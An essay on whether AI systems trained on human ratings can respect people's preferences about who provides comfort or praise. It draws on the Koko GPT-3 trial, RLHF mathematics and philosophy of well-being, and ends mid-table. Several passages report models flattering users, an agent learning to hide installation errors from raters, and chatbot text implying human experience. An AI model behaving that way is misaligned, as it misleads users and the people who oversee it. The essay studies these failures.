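# Should AI trained on human approval respect preferences about where benefits come from?

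## What does it mean to care where a benefit comes from?

People often care who or what gives them a benefit, as well as how good the benefit is. Someone may want comfort from a friend, praise from a teacher or a song from a singer, and still want it from that person even if a machine could supply something equally pleasant. A *source preference* is a preference about who or what provides a benefit, separate from how good the benefit feels. These preferences now matter in practice for AI because developers train many systems on human approval. In *approval-based training*, people judge a system's outputs by comparing answers, giving ratings or clicking a thumbs-up, and the developer adjusts the system to produce more of what they liked. The judgements show how much someone liked a message, but usually not whether they wanted a machine to write it.

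### The Koko experiment

An early public dispute over this began with Koko, a San Francisco nonprofit that runs an online peer-support service. A user posts a few lines about a problem, and a bot passes the post to another user, who replies anonymously. On the chat platform Discord, Koko promised to connect people with "real people who truly get you", according to Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023). In October 2022, Koko began letting some helpers use GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to draft replies that they could edit, send or reject.

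Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, announced the results on Twitter on January 6, 2023. His thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*, reported about 30,000 messages. Recipients had rated the AI-drafted messages significantly higher than those that humans wrote on their own (p < .001), and response times had halved, to well under a minute. Koko still withdrew the feature soon afterwards. "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work," Morris wrote. He attributed this to a machine having no lived experience behind the words "I understand" and giving up none of its time to think about anyone. He compared an electronic greeting card with a paper one that a friend has gone out to buy and post. Even if the words are identical, people may value the effort the friend made.

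Many readers took this to mean that Koko had hidden the machine from people in distress and told them later. The thread drew more than 8 million views and much anger, and Morris corrected them, saying that recipients had seen a notice from the start, "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". He told Gizmodo, in *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, that the "people" who stopped liking the messages were himself and his team. He told Fast Company Middle East, in *People are using AI for therapy*, that he had "misspoken" and that the replies seemed right to him when he tried the tool, but he did not feel supported.

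The correction did not end the argument about consent. *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023) reports that the notice did not describe what the bot had done and that recipients could opt out only by leaving the message unread. Helpers knew that a bot was making suggestions but not that GPT-3 generated them, according to Graber-Stiehl (2023). Morris told Vice that a university would have exempted the work from informed consent because Koko collected no identifying information and deceived nobody. Luke Stark, a media scholar at Western University in Ontario, told Vice that deceiving potentially vulnerable people should always raise red flags.

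After the correction, the case supports less than the original thread suggested. Recipients had a vague label in front of them when they gave the high ratings, so these were not *blind ratings*, meaning ratings given without knowing the source. The claim that the messages then stopped working rests on the impressions of the people who ran the service. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* gives a different version, in which users could often spot the bot's replies and disliked them once they knew. Morris said at the time that he had no official data to share, so the two accounts remain unreconciled.

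Better evidence came later, when Koko asked its users whether they wanted AI involved. *More people are turning to mental health AI chatbots* (Agarwal, 2024) reports that most opted out and kept to a strictly human service. It gives no figures, and some of those users may have been reacting to the scandal. Even so, machine-drafted messages had received high ratings on the same service where most users opted out of them. These results are compatible because the ratings measured how much recipients liked particular messages, while the choice concerned who should write them.

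### Source preference and its neighbours

The Koko users who opted out may have had a source preference, but other motives would have led them to the same choice. Someone has a source preference if they still care who provided the benefit when everything else is equal: the machine's words are as good as the person's, everyone has been honest about who wrote them, and nobody's living depends on which one is chosen. The preference can be for a machine or for a person.

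A man whose father has died might turn down comfort from a chatbot because he expects stock phrases. He believes machines are worse at this, and that belief should fade if he reads some of the chatbot's messages and finds them good. Another mourner might think the messages excellent and still want them to have come from his sister.

Simon Friis and James Riley tried to separate these two attitudes in a 2025 survey of 2,357 US adults, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Participants rated a sample of 940 occupations twice, once with AI as it stood and once imagining AI that outperformed people at lower cost. The share of occupations in which the public supported automation rose from 30% to 58%, so much of the resistance was about performance. Support did not change for clergy, childcare workers and therapists. One would expect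 strong source preferences in these occupations, but the survey measured something slightly different, because it asked about whole occupations and whether using AI in them is morally wrong. Someone could think it wrong to replace therapists with AI and still not mind being comforted by a machine, or could dislike a machine's comfort without thinking the replacement wrong.

Choices between a human and a machine are also mixed evidence, because people choose partly on how they expect the interaction to go. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather share it with a human or an AI chatbot. On average, participants expected more emotional support from a human and less judgement from the AI, and these two expectations were the main predictors of their choice. In two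 of the experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned people to a five-minute text conversation with a human or the AI, told them which it was, and asked them to rate the conversation. Among the 944 people in the analysis, the AI received higher ratings for support than the human only from those who had originally chosen the AI.

So *felt satisfaction*, how pleased or comforted a person feels, is distinct from a source preference by definition, but the two are related in practice, at least when people know the source. The experiment cannot show how much of the pattern is due to people getting what they chose, because researchers can't randomly assign people's choices, and those who pick a chatbot may be people whom chatbots suit.

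With praise, a source preference can be confused with a dislike of being deceived. A student receives a note admiring her essay, signed by her teacher, and later learns that software wrote it. Much of her anger may be about the signature. If she would have been content with an honestly labeled note, she was only objecting to being deceived. If she would still have wanted her teacher to read the essay and think well of it, she has a source preference too. Praise is harder to classify than comfort because a student also learns from a teacher's praise what an experienced reader thinks, and perhaps what sort of reference she can expect. Someone who wants praise only as a verdict on the essay could get the same thing from a sufficiently reliable machine.

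With art, caring about where a picture comes from is likely to be confused with wanting to protect human jobs. A collector who buys prints only from human illustrators may want illustrators to keep earning a living. That collector should be satisfied if a publisher sold machine-made prints and paid the illustrators anyway. The payment wouldn't matter to another collector, who wanted a picture that a person had thought about and drawn. Real people will often hold several of these attitudes at once, and may not know which one explains their choice until one condition changes and the others stay the same.

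### How approval-based training works

The best-known form of approval-based training is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Developers start with a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and can answer questions conversationally. Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day.

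1. The model writes two or more answers. One might tell the user bluntly to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. Another might say that this sounds stressful, then suggest a single practice run and some rest.
2. A *rater*, a person whose judgements the developer uses in training, reads the answers and marks which is better. The scale often runs from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other.
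3. Engineers fit a second model, the *reward model*, to a large collection of such judgements. It takes in any piece of text and gives back one number, an estimate of how good people would find it.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This repeats many times.

If raters tend to prefer the gentler answer, the system becomes gentler with everybody. Lambert credits RLHF with much of the warm and engaging manner that people now expect from chatbots. As of 2026, RLHF is one of several stages of training. A newer method rewards answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics, and some developers use other AI models for part of the judging that humans used to do. A computer can't check the quality of a condolence message in the same way, so human judgement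 remains the natural standard for comfort and praise.

The judgements come from paid raters and from users. Paid raters work under contract, in batches, from detailed written instructions about what counts as a good answer. Lambert notes that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular language models. A paid rater comparing two consoling messages may not need consoling. Users react to their own conversations and follow no instructions. They click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or pick one of two answers shown side by side. Image generators collect the same kind of signal. Midjourney, for example, offers several pictures for each request and uses people's selections in training.

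Training on users' reactions can change a chatbot's behavior substantially. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta fitted a reward model to the heart emojis that users leave on messages from the company's chatbot. About one message in a thousand gets a heart, and the hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and what the researchers call "AI bonding". When they trained a chatbot partly on this signal and tested it on live users, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, and its tone became more positive and bubbly. Too much of this training produced a model that kept signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!" to get reactions.

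OpenAI had a related failure in April 2025, when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals for GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to the combined effect of several changes, probably including the use of these ratings.

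Koko's recipients gave this second kind of feedback when they marked replies "good", "okay" or "bad". A reward model trained on those marks would have learned to favour messages like the ones GPT-3 drafted, but its data would not have included the users' later decision to opt out.

### Four things respect could require

Respecting people's preferences about where benefits come from could require at least four things of an AI system, or in practice, of the people who build and run it. A system can meet some of these requirements without meeting all of them.

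People should be able to tell that a machine wrote what they are reading without having to investigate. Koko's notice named the bot, but recipients could not tell whether the helper had rewritten the bot's draft or sent it unchanged. Disclosure also has a drawback, since labels can change how people react to the same words.

*Never claiming to be human.* A system that keeps quiet about its nature meets this demand but fails the previous one. This demand is still harder to meet than it looks, because a text can imply a human author without asserting one. In a demonstration that Morris posted, GPT-3 told someone who was struggling to become a better person, "It's hard to make changes in our lives". The word "our" implies that the writer is also a person with a life to change. Koko's bot also used to offer helpers openings such as "I've been there", which can be true of a volunteer but not of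 the bot.

*Honouring a stated wish for a person* means that the system hands over to a human, steps aside, or says plainly that nobody is available. Sending a clearly labelled machine message to someone who asked for a person is honest but still ignores the request. Koko's first trial did nothing to honour this wish beyond letting users leave messages unread, but its later opt-out did. Honouring the wish can mean slower help or none. Koko's users gave up replies that came twice as fast, and many people who would prefer a human listener turn to AI because they have no one to talk to.

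When nobody has expressed a wish, a system can still leave room for human sources or point to them. It might ask whether a friend knows what has happened, or avoid presenting itself as the only listener a person needs. Some services already make referrals for safety. Koko directs users at higher risk to crisis lines, and the mental-health chatbot Woebot told a researcher who raised suicidal thoughts to seek professional help, as Agarwal describes. A referral made out of respect for source preferences would also cover someone in no danger who would rather hear from a brother. But it could override a different source preference, which a referral to a crisis line rarely does. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, the people who chose the AI saw it as less judgemental than a human listener, and a system that kept steering them back towards other people would be ignoring that choice.

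## Why does approval data miss preferences about the source?

Approval data can miss a source preference because of when it is collected. Koko, for example, collected its ratings before it asked users whether they wanted AI involved. The data can also miss such a preference because most reward models learn from comparisons, which carry information only about the difference between two outputs. If a machine wrote both, a person's objection to machine authorship counts equally against each and cancels out.

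### How the source cancels out

The standard model of such comparisons goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each output a number u, its utility to the rater, and puts the chance that the rater prefers output A to output B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(u_A − u_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns the difference in utility between two outputs into the probability that one beats the other. Outputs of equal utility each win half the time, an output that leads by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by 2 wins 88%. Engineers fit a reward model by adjusting its scores until the formula predicts the raters' choices as well as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

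A *source penalty* is the amount by which a person values a benefit less because a machine provided it. Write utility as quality minus this penalty, u = q − p, with p = 0 for anything a person wrote. In the usual set-up, as *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes it, raters compare pairs of model outputs, so the penalty applies to both:

u_A − u_B = (q_A − p) − (q_B − p) = q_A − q_B.

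The penalty has gone, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind will not bring it back.

Suppose a woman who has just lost her job could get any of three replies. Replies A and B come from an AI and have quality 6 and 5. The third comes from a friend, is slower and clumsier, and has quality 4. The table shows what each reply is worth to her at three sizes of penalty, and how often raters who share her penalty would prefer A to B.

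| Source penalty | AI reply A | AI reply B | Friend's reply | Raters prefer A to B | Best for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 73% | A |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 73% | the friend |
| 30 | −24 | −25 | 4 | 73% | the friend |

With no penalty, A is the best reply for her, scoring 6 to the friend's 4. With a penalty of 3, the friend's reply is best, by 4 to 3. With a penalty of 30, she would rather get no reply than one from the machine, if zero stands for no reply. The comparison data are identical in all three cases. Comparing A with the friend's reply would distinguish the cases, provided that raters knew who wrote each one. A would win 88% of the time with no penalty, 27% with a penalty of 3, and almost never with a penalty of 30.

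Statisticians have long known that the Bradley–Terry model is identifiable only up to an additive constant, which means that adding the same amount to every utility leaves every predicted choice unchanged (*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, 2026). *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way of learning how strong people's preferences are, points out that if raters compare poems with poems and code with code but never a poem with code, the data give no basis for deciding whether a given poem is better than a given program. The same is true of machine-written and human-written replies when no rater compares one with the other. The reward model's score doesn't solve this problem, because the constant can differ from one prompt to the next. A high score for a condolence message means that it beat other machine-written condolences, not that a machine should have sent one.

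Other versions of approval-based training have the same problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that the mathematical structure stays the same when AI models do the judging. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, also relies on differences between outputs.

None of this is a defect for much of what a chatbot does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates the standard result that if raters see everything relevant and choose according to the formula, their comparisons determine all the utilities up to a constant, and that adding a constant never changes which behaviour is best. A system that can only send A or B should send A, whatever the penalty. The constant matters when the system has an option besides a machine's reply, such as leaving the matter to a friend.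 A chatbot often has such an option, because it can suggest that the user talk to someone.

### What a choice can reveal

Approval-based training can capture more than felt satisfaction, because raters choose between answers rather than report pleasure, and they can choose on any ground they like. Someone may pick a blunt answer about a medical symptom over a soothing one because it tells them what they need to know. Raters can likewise reveal a preference about the source of a benefit when the candidate answers lead to different sources.

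A third machine reply, C, could say that the woman's sister would want to hear about this and suggest calling her tonight. A rater might value C at 4 for the comfort it leads to and apply no penalty for the suggestion coming from a machine. Choosing between A and C, this rater would pick C 12% of the time with no penalty on A, and 73% of the time with a penalty of 3 on A. Enough comparisons by raters who penalize A would raise the reward model's scores for replies that send people to other people, even though nobody had asked the raters what they thought of machines.

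This depends on the language model producing replies like C, and on raters imagining being the user and following the advice. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, borrows a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen between choice ("what do I want?") and preference ("is X better than Y?"). Paid raters mostly answer the second question, about somebody else's problem, and could easily mark C down because it seems dismissive. Raters who favour C may do so because they think sisters give better comfort, which is a belief about quality.

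A source preference can also show up when the penalty varies with the content. "I know how much this hurts" may grate when a machine writes it, while a list of practical steps after a redundancy may not. The penalty can have a fixed part, which applies to anything a machine writes, and a variable part, which depends on the words. Only the variable part affects the comparison, because the fixed part still cancels. If reply A includes a claim to know how she feels, and loses 2 points because a machine wrote that claim, A falls from 1 point ahead of B to 1 point behind, and B now wins 73% of the time.

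Real preference data contain something like a preference about the source. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) measured how human a text sounds by using a small language model to estimate how much more likely the text was to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said". The study covered more than 400,000 examples from preference and usage datasets. The replies that people preferred were less human-like overall, by 4% in PRISM, a dataset with many conversations about contested values. For greetings, the preferred replies were more human-like, but not significantly. In a follow-up study, some raters gave reasons that directly concerned the source. One wrote, "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry", explaining that AIs do not feel things. Training passes this attitude on to models. When the researchers trained one on 500 randomly chosen comparisons, its replies also became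 less human-like.

Part of this finding has nothing to do with the source, since raters also found the plainer replies shorter and more informative. The datasets cover general use, and Cheng and colleagues point to other research in which people favoured more empathetic language when they wanted emotional support, so the finding may not carry over to condolence messages. Even if it does, a model trained on such comparisons will learn to leave out the sentences that sound false coming from a machine. Someone with a large fixed penalty for machine-written messages would then get a more tactful message, but it would still come from a machine.

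It is also unclear how settled these choices are. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts and found that 91% of the swaps went undetected. In a separate experiment on reward models, Wu had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the labels to halve the reward signal, and the usual accuracy measure barely changed. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a habit such as favouring familiar formats can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly and still reverse the ranking that raters would give if they thought about it. Reluctance to accept a machine's sympathy could be such a habit or a considered view, and the scores would look the same.

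### When raters do not know the source

In these examples the rater knows who wrote each reply. A rater who doesn't know can only apply the penalty in proportion to suspicion. If the rater thinks there is a chance m that a machine wrote a message, the message's utility becomes q − m × p. If the rater compares reply A with the friend's reply without labels and is equally suspicious of both, the penalty cancels again. A then wins 88% of the time however large the penalty is, even though a person wrote the other reply. Adding unlabelled human-written replies to the training data therefore does not help.

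A stronger preference for human comfort can even produce data that favour the machine more strongly, because people tend to assume that works they like are human-made. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that a machine wrote the machine's polished reply, A, and an 80% chance that a machine wrote the friend's clumsy one. With a penalty of 3 for machine authorship, A is worth 5.4 to the rater and the friend's reply 1.6, so the rater picks A 98% of the time.

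Lang and colleagues developed a general theory of raters who see only part of what happened. They had in mind systems like the ChatGPT of the time, which could read web pages the user never saw before the user rated its answer. In their main example, an AI agent installs software and a rater judges the work from a log. If the agent switches off error messages, a failed installation leaves the same log as one it never attempted. A rater who thinks hidden errors are unlikely will prefer this log to one that shows an error, so training on such judgements teaches the agent to hide its errors. The researchers use the term *deceptive inflation* for cases like this, where a system scores better in training by making raters overestimate its work more.

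They also describe the reverse, *overjustification*, in which a system gives up real value to avoid being underrated. Their example is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next week's. They prove, for cases where a given event always looks the same to the rater, that if training on such feedback favours a worse behaviour over the best one, the worse behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. A chatbot that wrote "I've been there" to people who were unsure whether they had reached a volunteer would show deceptive inflation if those people valued the message more because they believed it.

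The paper also shows that even if the developer knows exactly what raters believe when they see each log, the feedback can leave an *ambiguity*, a set of different values that would all have produced the same choices. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off the error messages, so the developer can infer only an average value for the two cases, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Likewise, a message from a sister looks the same on the screen as the same message from a machine, so the developer can infer only their average value from blind ratings. In the paper's small simulations with artificial raters, the standard method failed in all four test cases, and taking account of the raters' limited view fixed three of them. In the fourth, the remaining ambiguity still led the agent to hide errors.

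Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extended the earlier theory, which treated a rater's belief as a set of probabilities over everything that might have happened. No real person holds such a belief, so they instead modelled raters as believing that certain features are present to some degree. They cite a robotics experiment in which evaluators approved of a simulated hand that seemed to be gripping a ball but was only in front of it. A developer who knew about the mistake could count the approval as evidence in favour of gripping. Similarly, if a man liked a message because he believed his friend had written it, his approval is evidence in favour of messages from friends.

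Lang and Forré prove that a developer can recover all of a rater's values if the rater's beliefs across all the observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that could occur. To meet this condition for the source, raters must sometimes believe that a person wrote the message and sometimes that a machine did. Ordinary chatbot data lack this variation because users know throughout that they are talking to a machine. The work is theoretical, and its suggestion that large AI models could help estimate raters' beliefs is preliminary.

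Raters' beliefs about a system can change their judgements even when they see everything they are judging. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious drives more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015).

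The evidence is modest. Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the final analysis used 46 in each group and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. The effect was small (Cliff's delta 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap), and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The study also concerned what the car could do rather than whether a machine should be driving. Still, it illustrates that an attitude to a system shows in comparisons when it counts more against one option than another. Distrust of the car showed because it counted more against fast driving, where a mistake would be worse. General distrust would have counted equally against both clips and cancelled out.

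### What clicks and return visits record

Users who click a thumbs-up judge one reply by itself, so a penalty for its source doesn't cancel out. If reply A gives 3 points of value to someone with a penalty of 3 and 6 points to someone with no penalty, the first person should click less often. Clicks therefore record something about how much value users get, which comparisons between machine outputs cannot.

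The developer still has trouble using this. A low rate of thumbs-up could come from a good message with a large penalty or a poor message with no penalty. Training then uses the clicks to make some machine replies more likely than others, so a shortfall that affects them all equally doesn't change which ones training favours. The record also doesn't show that the friend's reply would have been worth 4.

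Return visits miss these preferences too, and they only reflect the people who stay. People who strongly want a human stop coming, which makes the remaining users look more content. The Koko users who opted out would have had no more machine-drafted messages to rate. People with nobody else to talk to may keep coming back even if they would prefer a human, so a developer who took frequent visits as a sign that users liked hearing from a machine would sometimes be mistaking loneliness for that preference.

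*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated, looking for conversations that could distort people's beliefs, take over their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. In one common pattern, users asked for complete scripts for personal messages. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for these effects had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The researchers caution that the ratings covered whole conversations and that they had no data on how the same users would have rated a different reply.

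The ratings did capture some regret. They fell well below average when users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". Those users saw the consequences while the conversation was still going. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues more generally that feedback collected during an interaction tracks immediate approval, and can mislead when what matters becomes clear only later. Someone who realizes a week later that she would rather have talked to her brother usually has no way to record that in the ratings.

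A reward model does not necessarily reproduce the bias in users' clicks. Sharma and colleagues also took 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over a person's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and had a standard reward model pick among them. The answers it picked were about as disempowering as the answers overall. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and these standards may have offset users' taste for disempowering ones. But a penalty that applied equally to all 32 answers would not have changed which one the model picked.

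### Praise and the thumbs-up

Training on approval can teach a model to give praise that makes people feel good at the expense of the honest opinion they also want. This happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. In its first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and described the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

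In a longer account that followed, OpenAI wrote that the thumbs-up signal was generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the company believed that its changes, taken together, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI released the new version based on the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

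This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and it includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The failure also differs from a missed source preference because flattery is a feature of the content, and one version of GPT-4o can produce more of it than another. An evaluation could have caught it, and the testers partly did. A dislike of being praised by a machine would have applied equally to the old and new versions, so the A/B test could not have detected it.

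In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how common flattery is and how it affects people. They gave 11 models 11,587 prompts, including requests for advice and descriptions of harmful acts. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum's community had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

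The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with either a flattering model or one that challenged them. Those who got the flattering model were 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, participants rated flattering replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. Participants in the live chat also trusted the flattering model more and were more inclined to use it again. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would reward replies that left people less willing to make amends.

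One of the experiments measured reactions to both the source of a reply and flattery. The researchers asked 801 people to imagine themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. They told half that a person had written the reply and half that an AI had. AI systems had written all the replies, and the wording was the same under both labels. The table gives the estimated effects in points on a seven-point scale.

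| What participants rated | Effect of flattery | Effect of the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.90 | +0.64 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.96 | +0.67 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.68 | +0.56 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.68 | +1.09 |

The human label raised all four ratings, and it raised trust in the adviser's integrity more than flattery did. The label made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so flattery affected those judgments just as much when people thought it came from a machine.

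The label effect is an imperfect measure of source preference, because participants were judging imagined disputes and may have expected a person to understand a quarrel better. Still, it was about 70% as large as the effect of flattery on both quality ratings and likelihood of returning. Cheng and colleagues could measure it only because they varied the label. In ordinary training every candidate reply comes from the AI, so the ratings would train the system to flatter but would not reveal the 0.64-point drop in quality ratings that occurred when people thought the adviser was a machine.

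## Can the source of a benefit matter to someone who would never notice the difference?

Some participants in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues believed that a person had written an AI's reply. Suppose someone in that position never finds out. A woman who has lost her job gets a message from her sister's account that comforts her exactly as much as her sister's own words would have. But the sister has set up software to answer her messages and never saw the news. Has the woman lost anything?

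This is a question about *well-being*, which in philosophy means how good a life is for the person living it. The example is artificial, since most people know when they are using a chatbot, but it separates the source of a benefit from people's feelings about that source. When people are disappointed to learn that a machine wrote to them, everyone can agree that the disappointment is bad for them. If the source matters only because of that disappointment, a developer could solve the problem just as well by hiding the machine or waiting for people to get used to it. Neither would be enough if the source also matters apart from how anyone feels.

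### The experience requirement

The *experience requirement* is the claim that nothing can make a person's life better or worse unless it affects their experience. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, defends it and uses it to argue for *hedonism*, the view that only pleasure and pain determine how well a life goes. The argument runs as follows:

- Nothing can benefit or harm a person without affecting what their experience is like.
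- The likely explanation is that benefit and harm consist entirely in changes to experience.
- The changes that count are changes in pleasure and pain.

Bramble argues that someone who thinks a benefit has to be both felt and real can't also accept the experience requirement, which rules out harm that leaves a person's experience unchanged. His example is a person who enjoys being famous and then loses the fame without hearing about it. If real fame was part of the benefit, the loss harms this person even though their experience stays the same. Likewise, anyone who thinks the sister's message benefits the woman only if it both comforts her and comes from her sister has to reject the requirement.

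Many people find it obvious that an event which never reaches someone's experience can't harm them. For those who don't, Bramble offers an argument from death. If fame or a satisfied desire could benefit someone without affecting their experience, it could do so after they died. But Van Gogh and Emily Dickinson won enormous fame after their deaths, and we still think of their lives as unfortunate. So nothing benefits the dead, and the best explanation is that they have no experiences.

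The first step is hard to reject, and Parfit, a well-known opponent of hedonism, makes much the same point. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines an exile who was determined to be a good parent. Because of the exile's mistakes, the children's lives go badly, but the exile never finds out. Parfit argues that anyone who thinks this is bad for the exile has no good reason to change their mind if the children's troubles begin only after the exile's death, since death merely guarantees that the exile will never know. Bramble and Parfit therefore agree that either hidden and posthumous harms are both possible or neither is, but they disagree about which. Bramble's argument will persuade only people who are more confident that the dead cannot be harmed than that the exile's life has gone worse.

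The appeal to Van Gogh is weaker. Bramble admits that posthumous fame might be slightly good for an artist, but sees no principled reason why the benefit must always be slight. It wouldn't have to be, though, because even a large benefit can fail to make up for years of illness, loneliness and despair.

Hedonists have other reasons to care where comfort comes from. A sister who knows about the job may ring next week or lend some money. The woman may find out that the replies were automatic, which could spoil years of happy memories. And if she knows that software wrote the message and feels less comforted, hedonists will count that as a loss. They have to conclude that she is no worse off only if the substitution changes nothing she ever feels.

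### Nozick's machine and Kagan's businessman

The best-known argument against this conclusion is in *The Experience Machine*, a short passage in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that stimulates the brain to produce any experience a person wants. While floating in a tank, they could feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend, and they wouldn't remember that it was a simulation. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs to stay outside to look after others. Nozick asks whether the person should plug in for life.

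If hedonism is true and Nozick's experience machine gives more pleasure than ordinary life, then life in the machine is better for the person inside it. Nozick expects readers to refuse to plug in, and gives three reasons. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with something deeper than a world that other people built.

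This argument most directly challenges the claim that things can benefit or harm us only by changing our experience, and that nothing else matters. A reader could refuse to plug into the experience machine and still believe that a benefit must be felt, even if feeling isn't all that matters.

The case of the deceived businessman is a stronger challenge to the experience requirement itself. The philosopher Shelly Kagan describes a man who dies content, believing that his family loved him, his community respected him and his business was thriving. In fact his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him so that they could borrow the car, his neighbours wanted his donations, and his business partner was embezzling. The comparison is with a man whose life felt exactly the same but whose beliefs were true.

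1. The two men's experiences are identical.
2. If the experience requirement is true, their lives went equally well for them.
3. The deceived man's life went worse for him.
4. So the experience requirement is false.

Hedonists have to deny the third step. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes two ways of doing so. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that we are really making a moral judgement, because the undeceived man contributed more to the world. The other reply is that choosing the undeceived life involves giving up no pleasure, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose it just in case. A preference for that life then shows very little about how much truth matters. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to measure the strength of a preference, but it doesn't explain why the deceived life seems worse and not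 just a riskier choice.

*Me and My Life* (Kagan, 1994) separates how well off a person is from how well the person's life goes. If a benefit to a person has to make some difference to that person's body or mind, the businessman may have been well off while his life went badly. One could likewise hold that the woman is fine, but that her life contains one less occasion when her sister thought about her. Someone who cares whether their sister thought about them has a preference about their life that no report of how they are doing would reveal.

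Neither example is about machines as a source of benefits. The person in the tank is cut off from everything and has false beliefs about nearly all of it, whereas someone can talk to a chatbot knowing what it is. The closest parallel is the businessman's children. They might have said the same kind words if they had loved him, but love was not their reason for saying them. Railton (1984) describes a husband, John, who explains his devotion to his wife, Anne, in terms of doing good. Nothing he says is unkind, but Railton thinks Anne might have hoped for a different explanation. If people want comfort partly for the comforter's reasons, equally good words from a chatbot would not satisfy that part of what they want.

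### Testing the intuition

Nozick never surveyed anyone about the experience machine, and later researchers have questioned what people's refusals to plug in show. They mainly suspect *status quo bias*, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. People may refuse because they are attached to the life they have, not because that life is real.

In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the choice. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole lives so far had been a simulation, and to say whether they wanted to disconnect. He told one group nothing about their lives outside, another that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, as The Chronicle of Higher Education reported.

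Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, surveyed first-year marketing and philosophy students. Some answered Nozick's original question, and others said what would be best for a stranger named Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. Boris would keep no memory of the choice. This was supposed to remove status quo bias, because respondents were choosing for someone with no single status quo. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, gave 81 people recruited online a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way.

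Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared a machine to a pill that would give people pleasant experiences without cutting them off from the world.

| Study | The choice | Chose reality, or refused the pill |
|---|---|---|
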